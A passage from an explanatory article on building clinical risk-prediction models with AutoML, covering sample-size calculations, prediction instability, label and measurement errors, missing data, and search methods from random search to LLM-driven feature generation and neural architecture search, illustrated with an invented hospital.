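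With 20 parameters and *S* = 0.9, the first factor in the denominator is −0.1 and the logarithm is −0.0562, so their product is 0.00562. Dividing 20 by 0.00562 gives about 3,560 admissions, of which 178 would end in death. The hospital has little more than half that number.

| Candidate parameters | Admissions needed | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,781 | 89 |
| 20 | 3,561 | 178 |
| 80 | 14,244 | 712 |
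| 300 | 53,416 | 2,671 |

The formula can also be solved for the number of parameters the data can support. All 2,000 admissions support 11, and the 1,600 left after setting aside a test set support 8. If the hospital used 20 parameters with those 1,600 admissions, the expected *S* would be about 0.80. A patient with a predicted 30% risk of death would then have an actual risk of roughly 22%.

The required sample size depends heavily on the guess for *R*². At 10% of the maximum, a model with 20 parameters needs about 5,390 admissions. At 25% it needs only about 2,100, which would make the hospital's data look almost sufficient. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess, based on published models for the same task. Published models that used later information, such as diagnosis codes from the same admission, have an inflated *R*², which makes the requirement look too small.

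Their free program, pmsampsize, also checks two other criteria and reports the largest of the three sample sizes. One limits the gap between the model's apparent and real fit, which takes about 1,180 admissions here. The other requires estimating the overall death rate to within five percentage points, which takes only 73 admissions. That margin is too wide when the rate itself is 5%. A margin of one point takes about 1,825 admissions, which the hospital has.

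Researchers often skip such checks or get them wrong. *Nomogram analysis of factors associated with prognosis*, a study of patients with sepsis and kidney injury, attributed the rule of ten events per predictor to Riley and colleagues, who had criticised it as too simple. The study had 113 events for an expected 10 to 15 predictors and described this as enough.

### Why the formula gives a minimum

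The formula relies on an approximation that works best for models of middling accuracy. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested it on almost 12,000 simulated prediction problems. For each one, they calculated the recommended sample size, drew 250 datasets of that size, built a model on each and measured the shrinkage the model needed. The target was 0.9. The average was 0.89 when the best possible AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75, 0.87 when it was between 0.75 and 0.80, and 0.84 when it was between 0.80 and 0.85. Below 0.70, the formula recommended larger samples than necessary.

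An *R*² at 15% of its maximum corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.77 in the hypothetical hospital. Overfitting is roughly inversely proportional to the number of patients, so the hospital would need perhaps a third more admissions than the formula gives, or about 4,700. A method that simulates data and refits the model until it finds a sufficient sample size missed the target by 0.004 on average, compared with 0.041 for the formula.

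A hospital has only one dataset and may be unlucky with it, so a sample size that is sufficient on average may still be too small for that hospital. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore distinguish a size that is sufficient on average from one that is sufficient in, say, 80% of the datasets a hospital might have drawn. The second requirement is stricter, especially for algorithms whose results change a lot from one sample to the next.

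They also compared the available methods on three examples. One resembles the invented hospital, with 10 predictors, an outcome in 6.3% of patients and an AUROC of 0.82. For a logistic regression, the required sample sizes ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Two simulation programs with the same target, a slope of 0.9 in 80% of datasets, gave 940 and 3,510. A hospital should treat any single estimate as a rough guide and be suspicious of a plan that works only with the lowest one.

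### Flexible algorithms need more

These calculations apply to regressions whose predictors the analyst chose in advance. An AutoML system also tries random forests and boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. These algorithms search for curved relationships and combinations of predictors that the analyst didn't specify, so they have far more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

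Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, simulated outcomes for patients from two British heart datasets of 217,216 and 54,081 patients. Their baseline was the sample size recommended for logistic regression to keep the average error in predicted risk below a target. When the simulated outcomes followed the kind of pattern boosting is built to find, boosting needed two to three times that size to meet the target. When the outcomes followed a random forest's own pattern, random forests still missed the target at twelve times the recommended size. When the outcomes suited none of the algorithms, logistic regression and boosting both reached the target at twelve times the recommended size.

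In Shamsutdinova and colleagues' three examples, machine learning needed on average 5 to 10 times as many patients as logistic regression. Multiplying the 3,560 admissions above by 5 to 10 gives about 18,000 to 36,000. This range is only a rough guide, because the multiples come from different targets and from datasets with at most 44 predictors or parameters. But the invented hospital has 2,000 admissions, which is far too few under any plausible multiple.

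*Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reviewed 62 publications from 2019. The algorithms that needed the most data had the fewest events per predictor, with a median of 8 for regression models, 3.4 for other machine learning models and 1.7 for ensembles. According to Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues, only 5 of the 62 publications justified their sample size.

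A search that includes logistic regression might still select it, and the larger multiples would then not apply to the chosen model. However, that selection would depend on validation scores calculated from the same few deaths.

### The same patient, very different risks

A model built on too few deaths depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the data. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, showed this by simulating 1,000 datasets of 100 patients each from the same population and building one model on each. A patient whose true risk was 50% received predictions between 14% and 85%, depending on the dataset. At 385 patients, the minimum their criteria required for this example, the average error was stable, but the predicted risks for individual patients still varied widely.

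A hospital has only one dataset, but it can imitate the others by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Build the model on all 2,000 admissions and note the risk it gives each patient.
2. Draw 2,000 admissions from the table at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including tuning and the choice of predictors.
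4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each patient in the original table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

A plot of the results has each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and their 200 new risks on the vertical axis. In a stable model, the dots lie close to the diagonal. Lines through the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new risks show the range for patients at each level of original risk. The average distance between a patient's new risks and the original one summarizes the instability for that patient. If the original model gave a patient 8% and five new models gave 3%, 6%, 9%, 14% and 20%, the distances are 5, 2, 1, 6 and 12 percentage points, which average 5.2.

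Riley and Collins did this with data on heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. "Lasso" in the table is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. In the models with 27 predictors, 20 of the predictors were columns of random numbers.

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average distance, in percentage points | Example: original risk and range of new risks |
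|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.3 | – |
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 300 (21) | 3.2 | 50%: 10% to 80% |
| Lasso, 7 predictors | 752 (53) | 1.9 | 40%: 20% to 60% |
| Random forest, 7 predictors | 752 (53) | 4.4 | 10%: 0% to 50% |
| Logistic regression, 27 predictors | 752 (53) | 3.8 | 30%: 0% to 90% |
| Lasso, 27 predictors | 752 (53) | 2.9 | 20%: 5% to 50% |

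The 752 patients were exactly the minimum for seven predictors. Riley and Collins also held back some patients to recalibrate the random forest's risks, but the average distance rose to 6.7 points because both the forest and the recalibration were fitted to fewer patients.

The AUROC gives little warning that a dataset is too small for reliable individual predictions. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a lasso model on 500 patients, 35 of whom had died, from a dataset of 40,830. Its AUROC was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of a model built on the full dataset. When they rebuilt the smaller model on resamples of its data, the AUROC mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, but the predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% ranged from about 0% to 80%. With the full dataset, the range was 15% to 25%. If doctors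 treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, some patients with an original risk of 20% would have had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below that threshold in another model.

How much this instability matters depends on how the predictions are used. If doctors act at a risk of 5% to 10%, a patient whose predicted risk ranges from 30% to 100% across models receives the same treatment under every model, and an unstable model may still help patients on average. Telling an individual patient their predicted risk is harder to defend if another sample of the same size would have doubled or halved it. The plot can also understate the instability, since resampling a small and unrepresentative table cannot add patients who aren't in it.

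For an AutoML system, step 3 means rerunning the whole search on each resample. If one search of 200 candidates takes 1,000 training runs, 200 resamples take 200,000, which is more than two days on one processor at one second per run. A hospital can start with a single penalised logistic regression. If that model's predicted risks already vary widely between resamples, a search over more flexible candidates is unlikely to make them more stable.

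### Wrong outcome labels

Sample-size calculations assume that the 100 patients recorded as dead are the ones who died. The effect of errors in the outcome column, known as label noise, depends on whether they occur at random.

Suppose the hospital's discharge file misses 20 of the 100 deaths at random and wrongly marks 1% of the 1,900 survivors, or 19 patients, as dead. The file then shows 99 deaths, so nobody would notice the errors from the total. A patient's chance of having a recorded death is 80% of the true risk plus 1% of the chance of survival. A model trained on enough of these records would therefore predict a risk of about 33% for a patient whose true risk is 40%, and 1.4% for one whose true risk is 0.5%. The model would still rank patients correctly, but its predicted risks would be too close together. With only 100 deaths, the errors also waste data the model needs.

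The same random errors in the test data make models look worse than they are. A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score only about 0.74 against these labels, because some of the patients it ranks as low risk are wrongly labeled as deaths. Even a model that ranked every patient perfectly would score 0.90.

Systematic errors can make a bad model look good. If 20 of 50 patients with advanced cancer die before discharge, but 15 of them die in a hospice wing that keeps its own records, the discharge file shows only 5 deaths. A model trained on that file learns that these patients have a 10% risk instead of 40%. The test data come from the same file, so about 10% of such patients appear to die there too, and the model looks well calibrated.

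An automated search cannot correct this, because it ranks candidate models by how well their predictions match the recorded outcome. A model that predicted the cancer patients' true risk of 40% would get a worse validation score than one that predicted 10%, so the search would discard it.

Death is one of the easier outcomes to record. Diagnoses are harder, because billing codes can list diseases that patients don't have, and the three sepsis definitions compared earlier identify different patients. Choosing the narrowest of those definitions leaves a model with 59% fewer events to learn from. If the hospital switches definitions partway through its archive, the outcome becomes more or less common for reasons unrelated to the patients. Any column that changed at about the same time, such as a test newly introduced by the laboratory, will then seem to predict the outcome.

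Only information from outside the table can expose such errors. The hospital can compare its deaths with a civil register, or ask doctors to read a random sample of files, which needs to include patients without the outcome. If the doctors find no missed case among 100 such patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 57 missed cases among 1,900 admissions. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more efficient check, in which a clinician lists patients who should be in the dataset and the analyst sees whether the software found them.

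### New machines, wrong units and typing errors

Errors in the predictors do less lasting damage than errors in the outcome, because an automated search can still use the outcome to detect that a predictor is useless. It can then drop the noisy column or choose an algorithm that tolerates the noise. This works badly when the errors differ between the archive and the ward, or between parts of the archive.

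Hospitals often change how they measure something without noting it in the patient's file. Van Maurik and colleagues describe a laboratory that switches from a machine with a normal range of 7 to 16 pmol/L for the thyroid hormone FT4 to one with a range of 11 to 21. A result of 10 is normal on the old machine and low on the new one. For the tumour marker CEA, one manufacturer's machines give values about 25% lower than another's. If a decision tree splits patients at a CEA of 5, switching to the machines with lower values would change a patient's result from 6 to 4.5 and put them in the other branch.

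If the analyst splits the archive at random, both the training and the test data contain results from both machines. The score then measures performance on that mixture, but every future patient will have results from the new machine. Training on older admissions and testing on the latest ones would expose the problem, as would plotting each laboratory column's monthly median, where a change of machine or unit usually appears as a sudden step.

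Typing errors affect some algorithms more than others. Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death for each unit fall in sodium, and someone types 14 instead of 140. The log-odds rise by 12.6, which takes a patient's predicted risk from 5% to above 99.9%. A decision tree would put the same patient in its lowest sodium group, which is also wrong but less extreme. During training, a few such values can also pull the regression's weight for sodium towards zero. Range checks catch impossible values such as 14, but not a 104 that should have been 140.

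Some entries are ambiguous. Van Maurik and colleagues give the example of "Hypertension: -", which could mean that the patient doesn't have high blood pressure, that nobody asked, or that the question didn't apply. They recommend involving a local doctor or nurse who knows how staff fill in the record, checking a random set of cases by hand, and documenting how the analyst built each variable, including any search terms used to extract it from free text.

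### Tests that nobody ordered

A value is often missing from a hospital table because a doctor decided not to order the test. Suppose doctors measure lactate in the first 24 hours for 400 of 2,000 admissions, and 60 of the 100 deaths are among those 400. Mortality is then 15% with a lactate result and 2.5% without one. Statisticians call this informative missingness, because the absence of a value predicts the outcome.

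Common ways of dealing with the gaps go wrong in different ways:

- Deleting incomplete rows leaves 400 admissions and loses 40 deaths. The remaining patients die three times as often as the whole group, so a model trained on them overstates the risk for everyone else. Its test score will hide this if the test set has only complete rows too.
- Filling the gaps with the median lactate gives 1,600 mostly healthier patients the typical value of the tested ones. A decision tree may still separate them, because so many rows share exactly the same number.
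- Adding a column that marks whether doctors measured lactate keeps the signal, and often improves the score. But the model then relies on the doctors' habits.

If a new rule required a lactate test for every patient, a model that relied on whether the test was done would become unreliable. With that as its only predictor, the model would give all 2,000 patients a 15% risk of death and predict 300 deaths when about 100 would occur. Testing on held-out admissions from before the rule would not reveal this problem, because doctors chose whom to test in the same way for those admissions as for the training data.

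For each column, a hospital can compare the share of missing values among patients who died and among survivors. Lactate, for example, is missing for 40% of the patients who died and 82% of the survivors. Differences this large are worth discussing with the ward before anyone chooses an imputation method, a way of filling in missing values. Missing values also reduce the information in a table of a given size. Shamsutdinova and colleagues noted that sample-size methods did not yet account for this. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) addresses that gap.

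### When the data are too few

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer predictors. In the pre-eclampsia example, going from 30 parameters to 20 lowered the requirement from 5,249 women to 3,500. The invented hospital could keep about 10, chosen by its doctors and from published studies. The choice should not depend on which columns are associated with death in the hospital's own data, because every column checked that way counts as a candidate. Combining related columns is acceptable if the method does not use the outcome. The hospital could also estimate performance by resampling instead of setting aside a test set, as Riley and colleagues recommend, which would leave all 100 deaths for building the model.

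Shrinkage, which pulls predictions towards the average, helps on average but is least reliable when data are scarce, because the analyst has to estimate how much to shrink from the same small dataset. If the model looks excellent by luck, the estimate is usually too low, so shrinkage is weakest where it is most needed. Pate and colleagues found that a bootstrap estimate was right on average in most of their simulations but could still be far off in any single dataset. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead builds resampling into training, with a penalty intended to keep each patient's predicted risk from varying between samples. This may make predictions more stable, but it doesn't increase the number of deaths in the data.

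Pooling data with other hospitals does add records. One more hospital of the same size would bring the total to 200 deaths, enough for 20 parameters under the formula. But the partners must first agree on the outcome definition, the prediction time and the units, and convert results from different laboratory machines to a common scale. Their patients may also differ. Van Maurik and colleagues cite a heart model from specialist centres that severely overestimated risks in an ordinary hospital, where patients were older and the outcome was less common. The hospital could also wait for more of its own admissions, although records that span many years mix old and new ways of treating patients.

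The hypothetical hospital could also take a published model and adjust just its average risk to fit local patients. This requires only a precise estimate of the local death rate, and the hospital already has enough data for that.

If none of these is possible and the plot shows that patients' risks swing widely, Riley, Pate and colleagues say it may not be sensible to build a model at all. The hospital would then keep relying on its doctors' judgement and any bedside scores they already use, while carefully recording outcomes until it has enough.

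## Choosing what to search over and how

Once a hospital decides its records can support a model, it has to tell the AutoML software which candidates to try and how to pick the next one. The invented hospital has too few deaths for a wide search, but its 1,600 admissions outside the test set are enough to illustrate each method.

### The search as a formal problem

An algorithm can score badly only because its settings are wrong, so a hospital that chooses the algorithm first and tunes it afterwards may discard the best option. Thornton and colleagues, who built Auto-WEKA, treated the two choices as one problem, combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation (CASH). With *k*-fold cross-validation, the software looks for the pair (*a*, *λ*) that minimises

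(1 / *k*) × [*L*₁(*a*, *λ*) + *L*₂(*a*, *λ*) + … + *L*ₖ(*a*, *λ*)]

- *a* is a learning algorithm from the list the user allows, such as a random forest.
- *λ* is one complete choice of that algorithm's hyperparameters, such as 500 trees with at most six questions in a row.
- *L*ᵢ(*a*, *λ*) is the error on validation part *i* of a model trained on the other parts. A hospital that wants the highest AUROC can use 1 − AUROC.

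In words, the software should train every allowed algorithm with every allowed hyperparameter setting, average each combination's error over the *k* validation parts, and keep the combination with the lowest average. No computer can try them all, because many hyperparameters can take any value in a range. A search method is a rule for choosing which few hundred combinations to try. The formula measures error on the validation patients instead of future ones, so a long search risks overtuning, which means choosing a combination that scores better than another in validation but does worse on new patients.

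In clinical tools, *a* is usually a whole pipeline, so the search also covers the steps that prepare the data.

### A worked search space: AutoPrognosis 2.0

Imrie and colleagues list every option in AutoPrognosis 2.0. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the stages are:

| Stage | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | Mean, median, most frequent value, MICE, MissForest, SoftImpute, EM, Sinkhorn, HyperImpute | 9 |
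| Reducing the number of columns | Variance threshold, principal components, independent components, feature agglomeration, random projection | 5 |
| Scaling | L2, maximum, min–max, normal, quantile, uniform | 6 |
| Classifier | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and 19 others | 22 |

A variance threshold drops columns that hardly vary. Principal component analysis replaces correlated columns with a few weighted sums of them. Scaling puts columns on a comparable range, so that a platelet count of 250 doesn't outweigh a creatinine of 1.2 in algorithms that measure distances between patients.

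With one fixed method for missing values, the options in the table give 5 × 6 × 22 = 660 pipelines. Letting the search choose that method too gives 5,940, not counting different hyperparameter settings or pipelines that skip a stage. The 22 classifiers have 66 hyperparameters between them. XGBoost, a form of boosting, has 11, and trying only three values of each would produce 177,147 versions. Testing them all with five-fold cross-validation would take about ten days at one second per training run. To predict when an event happens instead of whether it does, the system replaces the classifiers with seven survival models, including the Cox model.

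Many of these pipelines are nearly the same. A decision tree only asks whether a value lies above or below a cut-off, so a scaler that keeps the values in order barely affects it. Huang and Huang (2026), in *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization*, ran more than 18,000 pipelines on two small public health tables, one on diabetes with 768 people and one on stroke. Many pipelines performed almost equally well, and a few components accounted for most of the differences. On the diabetes data, removing redundant options saved computing time without making the results worse. On the stroke data, where the outcome is rare, copying some of the stroke cases in the training data raised the macro-F1 score from 0.656 to 0.677. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the people with and without the outcome.)

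Huang and Huang's search space also included the share of data held out for testing and the random seed. A hospital should leave both out of its own search, because the software could then raise a score by selecting easier test patients without improving the model.

After the search, AutoPrognosis combines its best pipelines into an ensemble, giving more weight to those that are more likely to be good based on the search results. If three pipelines give a patient risks of 8%, 12% and 10%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ensemble gives 9.6%. Averaging reduces the influence of any one pipeline's errors, but doctors then have several models to understand instead of one. The system therefore includes tools for explaining predictions, one of which can approximate the final model with an explicit equation.

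### Filling in missing values

Most learning algorithms need a complete table, so the choice of imputation method comes early in the pipeline. The simplest methods put the same number, such as the median, in every gap of a column. Iterative methods such as MICE and MissForest use the patient's other values instead. For the invented hospital's lactate column, they work like this:

1. Fill every gap in the table with a simple guess, such as the column's median.
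2. Take the admissions with a measured lactate and train a model to predict it from the other columns.
3. Replace the guessed lactate values with that model's predictions.
4. Do the same for every other column with gaps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the filled-in values settle.

MICE usually uses a regression in step 2, and MissForest uses random forests. HyperImpute, which Imrie and colleagues recommend as the default, runs a small AutoML search for each column. It chooses among five model classes with 29 hyperparameters in total, so it might fill in sodium with a linear model and lactate with boosted trees. The other methods in the table work on all columns at once. SoftImpute, for example, assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the data.

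None of these methods provides a way to check its estimates for untested patients. In the invented hospital, HyperImpute would learn from the 400 admissions with a lactate result, mostly sicker patients, and estimate lactate for the other 1,600, whose values may follow a different pattern.

The software should also refit the imputation method in each training run, using only that run's training patients. In their example, Imrie and colleagues imputed the whole dataset five times and then ran three-fold cross-validation on each completed copy, so the imputation also used values from the held-out people. This probably made little difference with hundreds of thousands of people, but it could inflate the scores from a table of 1,600 admissions.

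### What the search added in one large cohort

The example model predicted who would develop diabetes within ten years. The data came from UK Biobank, a research cohort of 502,467 volunteers who enrolled at British assessment centres between 2006 and 2010. Imrie and colleagues took participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes and gave the software 109 variables. They measured performance with the C-index, which resembles the AUROC but also takes into account when events happen.

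| Model | Variables | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| American Diabetes Association score | Its own 6 | 0.696 |
| QDiabetes Model C, a British risk score | Its own | 0.839 |
| Cox model fitted to UK Biobank | Those of QDiabetes Model C | 0.858 |
| Cox model fitted to UK Biobank | All 109 | 0.883 |
| AutoPrognosis 2.0 | All 109 | 0.888 |

AutoPrognosis beat the best existing score by 0.049. Fitting an ordinary Cox model to the local data accounted for 0.019 of that gain, and adding more variables accounted for 0.025. The automated search over pipelines added the remaining 0.005, which was statistically significant but small.

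The result is also weak evidence about hospital records, because UK Biobank invited volunteers to be measured, whereas a ward tests patients when a doctor is worried. The cohort is also about 250 times the size of the invented hospital's table.

### Random search

Random search is the simplest method. The software draws a pipeline and its hyperparameters at random from the search space, scores the result by cross-validation, and repeats until time runs out. Each try needs no information from earlier ones, so many computers can run tries at once.

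Random search also needs relatively few trials to find a candidate that ranks near the top of the search space. The chance that at least one of *n* random candidates ranks in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% at *n* = 59. A hospital that tries 200 candidates will almost certainly find one. But the ranking is by validation score, and a candidate in the top 5% of a poorly chosen space may still perform poorly. Random search is wasteful when good candidates are very rare or each training run takes hours.

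### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide what to try next, and it is the default in AutoPrognosis 2.0. It works in a loop:

1. Score a small number of starting candidates.
2. Fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the validation score of any untried candidate and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use an acquisition function to rate how useful it would be to try each candidate.
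4. Train and score the candidate with the highest rating.
5. Add the result to the data, update the surrogate and return to step 3.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate might exceed the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the best AUROC so far is 0.80. The surrogate predicts 0.800 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.780 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The expected improvement is about 0.002 for A and 0.008 for B. The software tries B, despite its lower predicted score, because B has a realistic chance of scoring much higher.

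Sampling error weakens this reasoning in a small hospital. With 80 deaths, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, far more than the 0.008 gain expected from the software. Candidates scored on the same patients share much of that error, so the differences between their scores are more reliable than the scores. Even so, the surrogate will partly learn which candidates happen to suit these patients.

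### Genetic programming

TPOT, an AutoML tool that Huang and Huang cite as an example of evolutionary search, starts with random pipelines, scores them and keeps the better ones. It then makes new pipelines by combining parts of two it kept (crossover) or changing part of one (mutation), scores those, and repeats.

For example, one surviving pipeline might fill missing values with the median, reduce the columns to principal components and fit a logistic regression. Another might use MissForest imputation and a random forest. Crossover could combine the second pipeline's imputation step with the remaining steps of the first, and mutation could then replace the logistic regression with boosting. Unlike a search over a fixed sequence of stages, this approach can also lengthen a pipeline or rearrange its steps.

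Evolutionary searches have to train many candidate pipelines. A search that starts with 50 pipelines and produces 50 more in each of 20 generations evaluates 1,050 candidates, which takes 5,250 training runs at five per candidate. Huang and Huang also criticise such searches as random and opaque, which makes a result hard to reproduce. Storing the random seed and a log of every candidate removes much of this problem.

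### Fixed portfolios and stacking

H2O AutoML and AutoGluon rely less on searching. Each mostly trains a prepared list of models, such as several versions of boosting, random forests and neural networks, with settings that its developers found to work on many datasets. It then combines them by stacking, in which a second model learns how to weigh the predictions of the first ones:

1. Split the 1,600 admissions into five parts and train each model in the list five times, leaving out a different part each time.
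2. Use each trained model to predict the risks of the patients it has not seen. Every admission then has one prediction from every model in the list.
3. Make a new table with these predictions as columns and train the second model on it.

Without step 2, the second model would give too much weight to flexible models, which predict their own training patients almost perfectly. With ten models in the list, the first layer takes 50 training runs, compared with 1,000 for a search over 200 candidates. AutoGluon can add further layers, and its final model may contain dozens of trained models. The hospital has to store them all and run them for every prediction.

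For the invented hospital, a portfolio has the advantage that its settings come from other datasets, so they aren't overfitted to these 80 deaths. The second model still learns its weights from those deaths, so a plain average of a few models may be safer.

### Features from time-stamped records

Every method described so far needs a table with one row per admission, but one patient may have six pulse readings in the first 24 hours and another sixty. Software can automatically summarize these readings in a fixed set of columns. The simplest approach computes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of every series. The widely used library tsfresh adds hundreds of other features, such as measures of how regularly a series rises and falls. It was not designed for measurements taken at irregular intervals, and its features often have no clinical meaning.

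A language model knows something about what the measurements mean. Karami, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *FeatEHR-LLM*, used one to write the code that computes the features. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the prediction task and the name, unit and summary statistics of each variable, but no patient records. It worked in two stages:

- For each variable, it wrote five short programs, each turning one patient's series into a number. A program might count the separate episodes of low blood pressure.
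- It also proposed 20 clinical questions that need several variables at once, and wrote five programs for each question.

The software gave the programs a helper function that reads unevenly timed measurements, discarded any code that failed to run, and repeated the process five times. It then ran the surviving programs on every patient and trained a boosting model called LightGBM on their output. With 35 variables, the programs can produce up to 1,375 new columns.

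Karami and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks from four intensive care datasets with 12,000 to 145,000 stays. Adding the new features to the simple statistics gave the highest average AUROC on seven tasks. The largest gain over the simple statistics alone was on one of the two respiratory failure tasks, from 0.780 to 0.841, but tsfresh did slightly better there, with 0.846. For sepsis, the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.921, compared with 0.901 for tsfresh. On the seven tasks where the new features scored highest, their lead over tsfresh was 0.003 to 0.020, while the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of each score. Asking the language model directly for a patient's risk worked far worse, with an AUROC of 0.62 for sepsis.

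More than a thousand new columns are too many for the invented hospital, whose 2,000 admissions support about 11 parameters in a regression. A doctor could pick a handful of the programs before anyone compares their results with the outcome. Somebody has to read the programs anyway, because a language model can write a plausible but clinically wrong definition, as Karami and colleagues warn. The hospital also has to remove everything recorded after the prediction time before it runs the programs.

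Free-text notes contain information that laboratory columns don't. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes SNOW, a chain of language-model agents that turns notes into columns. One agent reads the notes and proposes features, and another extracts a value for each patient. A third compares samples of the values with the notes and decides whether to keep, drop, clean or re-extract the feature. Other agents clean the values and write code to summarize them, for example by taking the highest value across regions of an organ.

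A logistic regression predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years had an average AUROC of 0.691 on basic structured data. Adding features from SNOW raised it to 0.761, and adding features that specialists had worked out by hand over about a year raised it to 0.771. Adding features that specialists chose and a language model extracted gave 0.732. Wang and colleagues also tried 14 ways of converting the notes directly into numbers, without named features, and none improved on the basic data.

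The study had only 147 patients, and the cancer returned in 11 of them. The researchers repeated their cross-validation 50 times on the same 147 people, so the spread they report (0.046 for SNOW) doesn't include the variation that would come from studying different patients. With 11 recurrences, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.09. This is too imprecise to establish that SNOW equals the specialists, or even that it beats the basic data, but the results suggest that the approach is worth testing on a larger group.

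### Searching over neural network designs

A neural network can take a patient's record as input directly, without first summarising it. A Transformer treats the record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures, and learns how much each code should affect the interpretation of the others. Neural architecture search automates the choice of the network's size and shape. Scoring each candidate design takes a lot of computation, because such networks usually need pretraining, in which they learn to predict hidden codes in many unlabelled records before they learn the clinical prediction task.

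*Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (Li, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces ATHENA, which aims to make this search more efficient. ATHENA searches over four values for each of four choices, giving at most 256 designs. The choices are the length of the list of numbers that represents each code, the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parts that compare codes in parallel), and the width of the processing step inside each layer.

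ATHENA saves time by pretraining one large network, the supernet, per hospital. Each smaller design is a slice of the supernet and inherits its weights, so it only needs fine-tuning on the task. On one graphics processor, evaluating 30 designs this way took 59 minutes on MIMIC-IV, compared with an estimated 900 minutes if each design were pretrained separately.

The shortcut works only if the slices rank in the same order as separately pretrained networks. Li and colleagues compared the two rankings for 150 designs. The rank correlation was at least 0.94 for predicting future diagnoses and drugs, but only 0.54 to 0.57 for death and 0.41 to 0.57 for readmission. The shortcut therefore gives only a rough ranking for the outcome the invented hospital wants to predict.

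ATHENA also guides its search with a prior built from results at other hospitals. Li and colleagues first evaluated many designs at four hospitals in the OneFlorida+ research network. For a new hospital, ATHENA finds the most similar of the four, based on features such as how common the outcome is, and retrieves its five best designs. It also fits a model to the results from all four hospitals to estimate which choices tend to help for each task. Networks that represent each code with more numbers did better on every task, whereas extra network layers helped for death and long stays but often hurt for predicting future diagnoses.

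Language-model agents then run the search at the new hospital. One proposes designs using the prior and the results so far, and a second checks them for duplicates and broken rules. Ordinary software fine-tunes and scores the accepted designs. A third agent decides whether to explore unfamiliar designs or refine the best ones. The software selects the design with the best average rank on four validation measures, including AUROC and AUPRC, and uses the test patients' data only once.

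Li and colleagues tested ATHENA at a fifth OneFlorida+ hospital and on MIMIC-IV, with six tasks at each. They compared it with random search, an evolutionary algorithm and two earlier searches guided by language models, in two ways:

- With equal computing time, the other methods had to pretrain every design separately. ATHENA had the highest average AUPRC in 10 of the 12 comparisons and was significantly better than all four rivals in 9. It won on all six MIMIC-IV tasks.
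- With the same supernet for everyone and up to 30 designs each, ATHENA ranked first in 9 of 12.

The equal-time comparison mostly measures the benefit of the supernet. According to the study's timings, pretraining a design separately takes about 30 minutes, so each competing method could try only two or three designs within ATHENA's time budget. Random and evolutionary search had identical scores on all 12 tasks, presumably because the evolutionary search ran out of time before it could start evolving designs.

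When the methods searched the same supernet, which isolates the effect of the search, the margins were small. For predicting death on MIMIC-IV, ATHENA's AUPRC was 0.798, compared with 0.795 for the best rival and 0.792 for random search. In eight of ATHENA's nine wins, its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the standard deviation of its own results across five runs. The prior helped more when each method could try only five designs, with ATHENA ranking first in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, the study's timings imply that, once the supernet is trained, fine-tuning all 256 designs would take about nine hours on the OneFlorida+ hospital's data and under five on MIMIC-IV.

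The mortality results also need a check for leakage. An AUPRC of 0.80 is very high for an outcome that affected at most 4.2% of patients at each hospital in the study. Li and colleagues keep only the visits available at the prediction time but ignore the order of events within a visit. If the input included diagnosis codes from the admission in question, the search would favour designs that make good use of those codes.

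ATHENA is of little use to the hypothetical hospital working alone. It trained its supernets for the two test hospitals on data from 54,410 and 42,494 patients, and building the prior took additional computing time at four other hospitals, which the reported computing time for the search excludes. ATHENA suits a large hospital network that builds many models.

### Pretrained tabular models

Other researchers avoid most of the search by training one model in advance for all tables. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is the best-known example. Its developers generate a huge number of artificial tables, each with its own invented relationships between columns and outcome, and train a Transformer to predict the hidden outcomes in them. A hospital then gives the trained model a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's row. The model predicts that patient's outcome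 in a single pass, without adjusting its weights.

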